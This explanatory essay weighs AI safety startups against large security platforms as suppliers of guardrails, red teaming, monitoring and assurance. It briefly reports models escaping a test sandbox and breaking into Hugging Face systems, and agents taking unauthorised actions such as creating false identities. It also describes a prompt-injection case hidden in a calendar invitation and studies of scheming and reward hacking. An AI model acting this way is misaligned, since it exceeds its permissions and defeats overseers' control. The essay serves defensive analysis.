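# Can a Market of Small Startups Supply Reliable AI Safety Tools?

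## What AI safety tools are and who sells them

AI safety tools are products and services that test, filter, monitor or assess AI systems. A company that builds a customer support desk or other product on a large language model can make its own tools, but many companies buy them from outside firms. Gartner, a research company, expects worldwide spending on securing AI to rise from $2.8 billion in 2026 to nearly $7.7 billion in 2028, according to *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Many of the sellers are startups only a few years old that depend on investors' money, and bigger security companies are now buying them. People in the field disagree about whether such a market can give customers effective, lasting protection.

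Much of the demand comes from AI agents, which use software tools to take actions as well as produce text. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than an embarrassing wrong answer from a chatbot, because an agent with access to a company's database can delete it.

### One request through an agent

An online shop might have an AI support agent that can look up orders, read the shop's help pages and cancel purchases. Before releasing it, the shop could pay for red teaming, in which testers attack the agent to find failures before others do. They send it requests it should refuse. They also try prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. The shop gets a list of weaknesses, which it still has to fix.

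After release, a customer asks to cancel order 123. Her message first goes through a guardrail, software that checks a model's inputs or outputs while it runs and blocks or changes some of them. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation of an open-source guardrail library, lists five stages for such checks. An input check screens the message for attacks and masks personal data. A retrieval check filters any help page the agent fetches, since an attacker can hide instructions in documents too. A dialogue check keeps the conversation on its permitted course, and an execution check examines the inputs and outputs of each call to a software tool. An output check inspects the reply before the customer sees it. Input and output checks are the most common.

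The shop may want a person to confirm the cancellation. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, explains how to set this up. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the software records a request for approval instead of running it, and saves the state of the run. Once an employee approves or rejects the request, the run continues from where it stopped, even if hours have passed.

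OpenAI warns that when several agents pass work along a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither catches a bad tool call in the middle of the chain, so the developer has to put a check right beside the tool.

Many guardrails are classifier models far smaller than the model they protect. They score each message and block any whose score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks they catch, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs they wrongly flag. A stricter threshold raises both rates, so a buyer learns very little from a seller who quotes only one.

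An observability tool records each step: the message, the page fetched, the tool call, the approval, and the reply. Recording alone doesn't prevent mistakes, but if the customer complains that the wrong order disappeared, staff can read the record and find the step that caused it.

Assurance is evidence from an assessor that a system or an organisation meets stated requirements. One example is certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the company AIUC. According to Sensiba, an audit firm that sells the service, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. The adversarial testing is repeated every quarter, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that recognises certified companies in its public registry.

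### Attackers, and the system's own behaviour

*Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product* (Zeltser, 2026) warns that some sellers use AI to protect ordinary networks and then market the product as if it protected AI. Lenny Zeltser, a security practitioner who maintains a catalogue of AI security products with Sounil Yu, tells buyers to name the asset that the product protects.

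Products that protect AI can have different aims. Security products defend a system against attackers, while AI safety in the wider sense also covers what the system does when nobody is attacking it. Two cases arose in tests with no outside attacker. In July 2026, according to Huxiu, OpenAI models in an internal test with loosened restrictions escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs of agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, including the creation of false online identities.

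Most products on sale address attackers and data leaks. The largest group in the catalogue is guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs and redact sensitive data. Zeltser compares this pattern to older web firewalls. Research organisations do most of the work on how AI systems themselves behave, and their best-known clients are AI developers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four such organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward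 hacking (scoring well on a task by means its designers did not intend).

The online shop cannot buy that kind of inspection as a ready-made product, though Apollo sells a monitoring product called Watcher and Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing agents' behaviour. The aims also overlap in practice, since an approval step gives staff a chance to stop a bad cancellation whether it comes from a fraudster or from the model's own error.

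### The sellers

Agent Security Index's *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) counts 83 tools for securing agents, which gives an idea of who supplies what. MCP, in the third row, is the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data.

| Type of tool | What it does | Open source only | Open source with a paid offer | Commercial only | Cloud provider's service |
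|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Block attacks, leaks and unsafe output | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent identity | Gives agents their own limited permissions | 0 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| MCP gateways and scanners | Control and check the tools an agent can reach | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Red teaming | Attacks models and agents to find weaknesses | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Runtime security | Finds a company's agents, watches them and enforces policy | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
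| Audit and observability | Records what agents did, step by step | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Commercial AI safety tools come from startups and from platform vendors, large companies such as Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike that sell many security products as one suite. A startup's product can become part of a larger company's range, as when Lakera Guard became Check Point's AI Guardrails. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer guardrails as part of their cloud services, and OpenAI builds guardrail functions into its software for developers. Buyers can infer little about the size of a tool's owner from its open-source licence. Agent Security Index lists free toolkits from NVIDIA and Meta alongside a small Python library whose code last changed in January 2024.

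Assessors are a separate group. METR is a non-profit, while Sensiba and Schellman, the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, are commercial firms. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and, as Zeltser points out, sells the insurance that certification makes possible.

### What "fragmented" means

A market is fragmented when it has many sellers, none of them dominant, and products that work poorly together. The number of sellers is the easiest of these to measure. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* lists 466 companies in 14 categories, 58% of them founded between 2023 and 2025. The same map had 294 companies on 8 June 2026, according to Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology*. Prompt Security is itself a seller, and its count of 466 is generous because it includes 148 older security firms that have repositioned themselves. Zeltser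 and Yu count 239, including only products that defend AI and that customers can already use.

By Zeltser's count, almost half of the 239 products protect prompts and other data while a model runs, but only nine help with responding to an incident and two with recovering from one.

Dominance is harder to judge because these counts cover vendors and products, not sales. Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole told Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that discovery tools, prompt filters, guardrails and products that audit a company's AI settings each answer "part of the question". A customer therefore buys several and connects them. The tools are partly compatible, since many use MCP and Google's guardrail works with any model, but rules written for one guardrail may not work in another.

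### How the startups pay their way

A startup usually spends more than it earns in its first years and covers the gap by selling shares to venture funds. The seed round comes first and typically pays for building the product. Series A usually comes second and typically pays for selling it, and later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on. The letter marks the stage and is a poor guide to the amount raised. Among the companies listed in *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), Pillar Security raised a $9 million seed round in 2025. In 2026, Straiker, founded in 2024, raised a $64 million Series A, while Reco, an older company, raised a $30 million Series B.

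Investors judge progress largely by annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions. Runway is the time left before a company runs out of money at its current rate of spending. A fund makes its return at the exit, when somebody buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. In some sales, called acqui-hires, the buyer mainly wants to employ the staff and often discontinues the product soon afterwards, so an exit that suits the fund can leave customers without a supplier.

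### What "reliable" means

A customer who asks whether a tool is reliable is asking four questions. Does it catch attacks without blocking too many honest users? Does someone keep updating it? Can the customer keep it, or replace it without great cost, if the seller closes, changes hands or raises the price? Can the customer trust the seller's claims?

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. The repository for LLM Guard, a free tool that scans inputs and outputs, was archived on 9 July 2026. Anyone can still copy and run the code, but its owner no longer updates it.

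A guardrail needs regular updates more than most software does, because attackers look for ways around it and the model it protects may change. A payroll program, by contrast, keeps calculating correctly without updates until the tax rules change.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the first effect in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using data from 2023. They trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. Without further updates, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector weekly on its own verdicts cut misses from 4% to 0.3%, with false positives held at 0.1%. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so its performance would probably decline faster against a determined opponent.

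More recent evidence comes from Sangfor Technologies, a security company that sells a guardrail in China. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sangfor's staff used to take between a few days and a couple of weeks to harden the product against one new threat, and managed three or four a month. An automated system now does it in 16 to 24 hours with about two hours of human work, and in two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. Some of the paper's authors work for Sangfor, so the reported speed is partly a seller's account of its own product. The old pace is more relevant to small vendors, because those without such a system presumably still work at about that speed.

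Updating a model can make its guardrails less accurate, even without an attacker. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrails that read a model's internal activity. They set each guardrail to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A shop that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them instead of about 100.

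A common quality score, which measures only whether harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, hardly changed, so a vendor who watched only that score would not have noticed the problem. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases in the first set of tests, but it doubled or halved in only three of nine in the second. A filter that reads only text does not depend on the model's internals in this way. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts takes little work and brought the rate back to its target in the first set, but someone has to do it after every update.

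A guardrail needs upkeep, so a customer who buys one depends on the seller's staff long after the demonstration. There are four views on how a market might provide that upkeep. One is that many startups, competing for customers and learning from them, will supply the protection companies need. Another is that protection will last only as part of the large security platforms that customers already run. Sceptics of both views hold that buyers cannot tell good tools from bad, so competition does not reward the tools that work. Others argue that assessors independent of the AI developers are essential, whoever sells the tools.

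## The case for competing startups

Most people who want more AI safety startups worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Much of the field's research happens in grant-funded non-profits, and these advocates think more of it should happen in companies funded by sales. They compare startups mainly with non-profits and much less often with established companies such as Microsoft or Palo Alto Networks, though some of their arguments apply there too.

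Nearly everyone making this case has a stake in the answer. Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* urges the industry to make safety profitable. Ralston founded SAIF, a venture fund that invests in companies trying to do so, and his examples, which include AIUC, come from its portfolio. Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023) lists products that a safety company could sell, and the next year Ho co-founded one such company, Goodfire. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024) comes from AE Studio, a consulting firm that hopes to launch such companies. Hobbhahn wrote *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) in a personal capacity, but he runs Apollo Research, which was turning from a non-profit into a company at the time. SAIF is one of its investors, according to Apollo Research (2026). Founders and investors know things about selling that outsiders don't, but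 these writers argue mostly from analogy and experience and offer little data on how safety startups have fared.

### Money

Ho first argues that a company with venture capital can grow faster than a charity because it isn't limited by what donors will give. *Consider starting a for profit company instead*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the practical ceiling for a non-profit at about $30 million a year, which many companies exceed. Hobbhahn thinks safety research will soon need more than that, because he expects that an organisation that automated its research could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing alone in 2026 or 2027.

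Goodfire raised $150 million in a single round in February 2026. Coefficient Giving, which supplies a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety, had by then given away roughly $4 billion in total, judging by a comparison in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Goodfire's round equaled about 4% of that total, which included grants for global health and animal welfare as well as AI.

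The Effective Altruism Forum essay also argues that donors who care about safety already spend their money fairly well, while investors mostly fund things of little altruistic value. A founder who raises a million dollars from investors may therefore do more good than one who raises the same amount from a donor with other good projects to fund.

But the gap between investors' and donors' money is closing fast. In March 2026 Transformer valued the pledges of Anthropic's seven founders, who say they will give away 80% of their shares, at $37.8 billion. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) puts the figure at $112 billion, based on the share price at the company's stock market debut in November. He also cites an estimate that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If a twentieth of that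 went to AI safety, the field would get nearly $2 billion a year, or about a dozen funding rounds the size of Goodfire's. Much of the money may go to malaria nets or political campaigns instead, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Ho's claim that investors have far more to offer than donors was reasonable at the time, but it could prove wrong in the next year or two.

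The remaining argument is about who chooses what to fund. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* points out that AI safety has relied on a small group of trusted grantmakers, and that this group can't grow a hundredfold if the funding does. Manifund, a non-profit donation platform, thinks customers can do some of the choosing. Luthien (2026), a small organisation that gave up its non-profit structure this year, complained that grants moved more slowly than its market. It also converted because the startup accelerator it had joined accepts only for-profits. Conversions like this one are weak evidence that the company form works better, since some founders convert to meet an accelerator's entry rules.

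### What revenue teaches

A company can learn within days whether users will pay, while a charity may wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds to learn what a grantmaker thinks. Dave Orr, who has long worked with the boards and funders of non-profits, made the same case in a reply to Woods in *Should you start a for profit AI safety org*. He argued that even a brilliant test for dangerous behaviour achieves nothing if no AI developer adopts it, and that someone selling the test finds out early if none will.

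Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, answered that customers tell a company about their own immediate problems. Listening to them will make it good at building what sells, but it may learn nothing about whether it has made AI safer. She thinks grants distort an organisation's aims slightly and sales distort them massively, so she tells founders to try the non-profit route first.

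The online shop from the previous section shows where each of them is right. If its guardrail blocks honest customers, the shop hears about it the same afternoon and complains to the vendor. The shop also notices a slow tool or a confusing dashboard. But an attack that gets past the guardrail and copies a few addresses may go unnoticed, and if a failure affects one shop in a thousand each year, the other 999 have nothing to report. Vendors should therefore learn a lot from their revenue about false positives and convenience, and much less about how well their tools detect rare harms.

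The reason a company buys a tool can weaken the signal further. Judging by finance and cybersecurity, Ho expected companies to spend a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. That would support large businesses. But if the shop buys a guardrail so that it can say on a corporate client's questionnaire that it has one, almost any guardrail will do.

Hobbhahn accepts much of this. He calls safety products a good idea if and only if pleasing the customer also makes advanced AI safer, and he sees two ways that could happen. First, a method may carry over, as when a company builds a well-calibrated monitor for everyday faults and then uses it to detect scheming. Second, the same defence may work against both human and AI threats, as when access controls that stop a dishonest employee also restrain a misaligned model. If too little carries over, he says, building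 a product is a distraction. He thought monitoring was the most likely to succeed, but acknowledged in January 2026 that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

Researchers could test whether a monitor that a vendor has refined on customers' ordinary failures also gets better at catching deliberate sabotage. They could plant sabotage by an agent and compare how much of it the refined and original monitors catch. If the refined monitor catches no more, the case for learning from customers applies only to problems customers already notice.

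That would still be of some use to the shop, which mainly wants its agent to stop leaking data and cancelling the wrong orders. The market argument is strongest for problems like these, where the people affected can pay for a solution. Ralston concedes that profit alone probably won't deal with mass surveillance or existential threats from misaligned systems, and Hobbhahn would leave theoretical research and most governance work to non-profits.

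### From a paper to a product

Suppose a researcher publishes a better way to detect prompt injection. To use it, a company needs an engineer to read the paper, write the code and maintain it. If a vendor sells the method, the company can pay for it instead. Advocates think this difference explains why so much safety research never reaches the companies that deploy AI.

They also see many places to put such products. Some compare an AI request to a card payment, which passes through the shop's terminal, a payment processor and a card network before a bank releases the money. It would be odd to leave every fraud check to the bank, even though all card fraud in some sense ends there. Hobbhahn likewise thinks the AI developers matter most, but he doubts that companies racing each other will cover every danger. He therefore wants further layers of defence where businesses use the models.

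The comparison holds up well, but it doesn't show that the layers must come from startups, or from companies at all. Free tools also spread. Hobbhahn's own examples of great tools include Inspect and Docent, which he credits to non-profits, and open-source tools make up a good part of the Agent Security Index. A paid product adds a contract and someone to call when an update breaks the filter. Because guardrails become outdated quickly, that support may be the better argument for selling them.

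Safety startups could also make regulation easier to pass. Legislators hesitate to require a safeguard that doesn't exist, and rules plausibly pass more easily when compliance has a known price. AE Studio makes a version of this argument, saying that safety companies could build the tools that strong oversight needs and help defend that oversight against the rest of the industry. Governments can still act without such a market. They can order companies to test their systems or report incidents with their own staff, and they can set a deadline for a safeguard that nobody sells yet. A requirement written around existing products may also fix in law whatever vendors happened to be selling that year.

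Advocates also cite Volvo, which opened its patent on the three-point seatbelt to other carmakers. Volvo was an established manufacturer by then, so the example better supports relying on big companies for safety than relying on startups.

### Many attempts, most of them failures

AE Studio's central argument is that many teams should try conflicting ideas, including neglected ones, because nobody knows how to align advanced AI. If somebody did, one large engineering project might be the best way to do it. Most of these attempts will fail, but AE Studio expects the few successes to make up for the failures.

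Fifty startups can try fifty guardrail designs against attackers who keep changing their methods, more than the handful that a big security platform vendor can build or buy.

The startups may not actually try fifty different designs. AE Studio admits that much depends on whether startup funding encourages founders to pursue different ideas or follow the same fads. Zeltser's catalogue lists many guardrails and almost no recovery tools, which suggests that founders are following the same fads. Products in a crowded category could still work differently, and running them all on the same set of attacks would show whether they miss the same ones. If twenty guardrails miss the same prompts, a buyer is hardly better off with twenty sellers than with one.

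An investor with thirty companies can plan for most of them to fail, but that is a poor plan for a founder with one company or a customer with one supplier. A commenter on AE Studio's essay warned that founders tend to copy the risk appetite of funds that hold many companies. AE Studio suggests letting safety startups own small stakes in each other. That might console a founder whose startup fails, but it doesn't help the shop, which probably bought one guardrail and now has to replace it.

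Advocates reply that a company's failure is at least visible. If nobody buys its product, it runs out of money and others can learn from the mistake, whereas a research group may work on the wrong problem for years if its funders keep supporting it. Orr thinks the typical new non-profit makes no difference to the problem it set out to solve. Woods partly agrees, but she thinks the typical for-profit in this field makes matters slightly worse, so she would prefer a non-profit that has no effect.

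A startup's bankruptcy shows that its sales were weak, which doesn't necessarily mean its product was bad. A startup with an excellent detector and no sales staff can close while one with a mediocre detector and a good sales team grows. Visible failures therefore help buyers only to the extent that better tools sell better, which sceptics of this market deny.

### Drift

The most common objection is that safety companies stop working on safety. Hobbhahn described how this can happen in a 2023 comment on Ho's post. An organisation might start out testing the most advanced models because they are the riskiest, but soon notice that only a few companies build them, while many others would pay well for tests of their ordinary applications. Investors and the prospect of growth would draw it towards the second group. Each step would seem reasonable, some staff would join only for the product, and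 turning back would get harder. Ho agreed that the business model, the culture and the choice of investors were critical.

Two years later Hobbhahn adopted this approach at his own organisation, and he still gives the warning. His 2026 essay describes companies that start by selling safety tests and end up selling capability tests or training environments, because AI developers pay more for those. He says he is at risk of motivated reasoning himself.

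Some of this drift would help the online shop. An evaluator that leaves frontier models for ordinary applications is now working on problems closer to the shop's, even if that disappoints its founders. The greater risk to customers is a vendor that leaves safety for a more lucrative business and stops maintaining its old product.

Some founders have tried to bind themselves to their company's mission. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission first. Luthien's founders hold shares with seven times the normal votes, but they have put off appointing the director who is meant to guard the mission. Manifund, which favours for-profits, says public benefit corporation status offers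 little enforcement and is "definitely not sufficient".

Goodfire shows how hard drift is to diagnose, since whether it has drifted or just followed its research is a matter of opinion. The company works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Ho's 2023 list included software that would explain a model's behaviour to companies that needed explanations. *Intentional design* describes how Goodfire now also wants to use such tools during training, to change what a model learns. In a discussion that themanxloiner, a user of the forum LessWrong, opened in February 2026, a critic objected that this could make the tools unreliable, because the model may learn to look right to them without being right. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, answered that he would not endorse the method for a risky frontier model without a strong solution to that problem. He did not rule out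 selling to the leading AI developers, but thought they would be terrible customers because they are few and could easily build the technique themselves. The critic was partly reassured.

The advocates also reply more broadly that every kind of funding distorts an organisation's priorities. Academics chase publications, and non-profits learn what grantmakers like. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reports that Coefficient has acknowledged its large share of AI safety philanthropy and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Money from Anthropic's staff will create a further problem for non-profits that assess Anthropic. METR already refuses donations from AI companies and their executives.

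This reply shows that non-profits have bad incentives too, but not that the two sets of incentives are equally bad. Someone could test that by listing the organisations founded for AI safety in a given year and checking five years later how many of the companies and how many of the non-profits still spend most of their effort on it. It is too early to do this for Goodfire, which is about two years old, or Apollo, which has been a company for less than a year.

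### Faster deployment

One commenter on Hobbhahn's 2026 essay, who was considering building safety monitors himself, worried that they might really be "things that make AI more reliable" for business. Without monitors, companies might distrust their agents and use fewer of them. He proposed testing any such project by asking whether an AI developer that cared only about money would also build it.

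Hobbhahn replied that good monitors will probably make commercial AI more useful but are unlikely to speed up the most advanced research, where hundreds of people already work full time. AE Studio similarly argues that capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers so heavily that any accidental help safety startups gave to capabilities work would be negligible. Ralston goes further and presents faster adoption as a benefit. Passengers board aircraft without worrying because flying became safe, and he expects trust to increase the use of AI in the same way.

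The first two replies concern the pace of AI research and don't address what happens when businesses hand more work to agents. A tool that halves the number of accidents per agent will still leave more accidents overall if it leads companies to run three times as many agents. How strongly companies respond is an empirical question, and customers could look for the effect in their own records. A shop that installs a guardrail and then stops asking staff to approve cancellations has replaced one protection with another, and it can judge the change by comparing how many orders were wrongly cancelled before and after.

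## The case for tools built into large security platforms

Many people in the security industry think AI safety tools will last only if bigger companies own them. A guardrail needs regular updates, and a startup stops supplying them when its money runs out. A platform vendor can pay for these updates from its other sales. It also has support staff and existing contracts, and sometimes its equipment already handles the customer's traffic.

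The people making this case have a commercial interest, as do the founders and investors who favour startups. Much of the case comes from vendors explaining their own purchases and from analysts whose clients include those vendors.

### Money and staff

F5, which sells software that manages and protects network traffic, agreed in September 2025 to buy CalypsoAI, a guardrail startup, for $180 million. The price was more than four times the funding CalypsoAI had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025), so the startup had raised less than $45 million. F5's revenue was $780 million a quarter, or about $45 million every five days.

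F5's latest purchase shows how long a company of its size can wait for a return. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it would pay about $700 million for Zenity, whose software finds the AI agents in a company's network and checks their actions against rules. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, reports that F5 will use a $500 million loan and has cut its forecast of this year's adjusted earnings per share by 4.1%. Combining the products will lower F5's margins, which it doesn't expect to grow again until its 2029 financial year. F5 can carry out this plan as long as its shareholders stay patient, whereas a startup would need new investors.

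Staff matter too, because updating a guardrail by hand is slow, as Sangfor found. Zenity has more than 30 threat researchers (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*), and F5 has its own research lab. But a big budget helps customers only if the owner spends some of it on the guardrail.

A large vendor can also serve customers that startups can't. Some hospitals and government departments have to keep their data in their own country or their own buildings. Young companies struggle to build and staff for every country's rules, according to *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, an article for security chiefs by the research company Forrester. F5 designed its AI suite to run on customers' own servers, including on networks cut off from the internet, according to Security World Market's *F5 acquires SurePath AI and launches AI security platform*.

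### One contract

Forrester tells customers that prompt filtering, model scanning and similar functions will appear inside the firewalls and threat detection software they already use, so they won't have to connect separate products themselves. The online shop would avoid a second purchasing process and a security review of a supplier it has never heard of.

Built-in tools could matter most to companies with no protection at all, because a mediocre filter that comes switched on with the firewall may prevent more harm than an excellent one they never buy. In March 2026 a director at Enterprise Technology Research, a survey firm, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that 37% of organisations had agents in use or in testing, up ten percentage points in a year. 20% said they had no controls specific to agents, and only 3% had broad ones.

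Gartner (2026) expects more than half of enterprises to use AI security platforms by 2028, and sees value in monitoring AI use and enforcing rules in one place. A startup could sell such a platform, so the forecast supports central control more than large vendors.

### Controls in the path of traffic

The technical argument is harder for a startup to answer. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, illustrates it with a calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. An agent processes the invitation, follows the instruction and exposes files and passwords from the systems it can reach. Every step is within the agent's permissions, so a firewall that checks requests one at a time finds nothing to block.

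Zenity's software records what each agent is for and what it can reach, so it can flag an action outside the agent's job. However, it enforces its rules through connections to other companies' agent platforms, so its enforcement is limited to what each platform allows. F5's controls sit between agents and the applications and models they call. The controls can stop a request there, but they lack Zenity's information about the agent.

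F5 plans to combine Zenity's technology with its own. F5's controls would use Zenity's profile of an agent to recognise its normal behaviour, and F5's traffic data would help train Zenity's detection models. The agent could still read the invitation and do its work while F5's controls blocked the hidden instruction.

CrowdStrike's software runs on customers' computers and servers, which gives the company a different kind of control over an agent. In November 2026 it introduced the AI Kill Switch. An administrator can use it to shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). A startup's text filter can reject a message but usually can't do any of these things.

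F5 and Zenity could have shared data without a merger. The spread of MCP shows that competing companies can agree on a common connection standard. But a partner can raise its price or side with a competitor, and customers have to trust two companies with their traffic. A merger removes some of these problems. Nobody can yet test how well the combination works, because F5 will integrate the products only after it completes the purchase, which it expects to do by April 2027.

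A control that every request must pass through can also slow down the systems that depend on it. Fiddler AI, one of the startups CrowdStrike is buying, says its filters add less than 80 milliseconds to a request. A customer of the online shop wouldn't notice one such delay, but an agent that made 50 filtered calls in a row could take up to four seconds longer.

### The acquisitions

Security vendors have mostly bought these tools instead of developing them. Forrester counted eight purchases in 18 months, totaling more than $2 billion. Momentum Cyber's *Q1 2026 Cybersecurity Capital Markets Review* (2026) counts more purchases of AI security companies in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Momentum Cyber advises companies on such deals, so it has a reason to make the market sound urgent.

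Disclosed prices come from the companies, and reported prices come from the press or a deal adviser. Forrester doesn't give a source for most of its figures.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | What its product does | Price | Basis of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Tests and validates models | About $500m | Forrester, estimate |
| Apr 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Scans models and tests AI systems | $650m | Forrester |
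| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Finds weak points in a company's use of AI | About $105m | Forrester |
| Aug 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitors staff use of generative AI | About $250m | Forrester |
| Sept 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Governs a company's use of AI | $300m–350m | Forrester |
| Sept 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Guardrails | $180m | Disclosed |
| Sept 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Guardrails | About $300m | Forrester |
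| Sept 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Protects prompts | $260m | Forrester |
| Oct 2025 | Veeam | Securiti AI | Secures and governs data, including data for AI | $1.7bn | Reported |
| Nov 2025 | Zscaler | SplxAI | Red teaming | – | No figure |
| Jan 2026 | CrowdStrike | SGNL | Controls access for people and agents | About $740m | Reported |
| Feb 2026 | Check Point | Cyata | Finds and controls agents | Part of $150m for three companies | Reported |
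| Feb 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Secures agents on employees' computers | $400m | Reported |
| Feb 2026 | Proofpoint | Acuvity | Monitors and controls AI use | – | No figure |
| Feb 2026 | Varonis | AllTrue.ai | Monitors and controls AI behaviour | $126m or $150m | Reports differ |
| June 2026 | F5 | SurePath AI | Finds AI use that staff have not declared | – | No figure |
| Aug 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | AI security and compliance | – | No figure |
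| Aug 2026 | Fortinet | Virtue AI | Tests AI systems and protects them while they run | – | No figure |
| Nov 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Observability and guardrails | $400m | Reported |
| Nov 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Red teaming | $95m | Reported |
| Dec 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Monitors and controls agents | About $700m | Disclosed |

Reports differ on some of the prices. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) says Varonis paid $150 million for AllTrue.ai, while Momentum Cyber gives $126 million. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) gives a price $200 million above F5's own figure. F5 is also offering shares to keep Zenity's employees, according to EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026), and these shares may account for part of the gap.

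In 2025 the buyers mostly bought tools that check prompts, models or employees' use of chatbots, though Otto also lists Veeam's much larger purchase of a data security company. In 2026 they turned to tools that deal with agents. For example, according to *CrowdStrike to Acquire Identity Security Firm SGNL* (Waters, 2026), SGNL's software manages in real time what people and agents may access.

The buyers in the two August deals were different kinds of company. Fortinet, which sells network security as Check Point and Palo Alto Networks do, acquired Virtue AI for its testing and runtime protection, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). Anaconda, which supplies software to data scientists and developers, is adding Enkrypt AI's security and compliance tools to its development platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires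 Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

CrowdStrike's November deals cover agents both before and after release. Dreadnode runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents before release. Fiddler is mainly used after release, to trace an agent's decisions and keep records for auditors. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, which come from a Wall Street Journal report cited in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026).

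Platform vendors are also buying each other. On 23 November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, whose software controls access to company networks, for $43.9 billion in shares. The two companies expect to start with more than $10 billion in combined annual recurring revenue (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*). The eight startups on Forrester's list together cost about 6% of Zscaler's price. AI safety tools are still a small part of these companies' business and compete with everything else for managers' attention.

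### Why companies buy and founders sell

Forrester says the buyers wanted specialists, a faster way to market and startups with some early sales to big companies. Most of all, they wanted to avoid being "the only major player without an AI security story". Customers should worry about that motive, because a weak product can give a buyer such a story almost as well as a good one.

The terms of recent deals suggest that buyers value the staff. CrowdStrike will pay part of the price for Fiddler and Dreadnode in shares that vest gradually as conditions are met, and F5 has a retention offer for staff at Zenity. These terms give the people who understand the detectors a reason to stay for a while, which helps customers who depend on their updates.

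The purchases also show how much the suites lacked. CrowdStrike (2025) said that Pangea would help it deliver "the industry's first complete AI Detection and Response". Within 14 months it had agreed to buy three more companies to protect agents. F5 launched its AI Security Platform on 23 June 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *F5 Launches AI Security Platform to Control Enterprise AI Risk* (2026). Less than six months later, F5 said that Zenity would cover uses its existing technology didn't. This may be evidence that large owners keep investing as threats change, and it is also a good reason to disregard vendors' claims that their products are complete.

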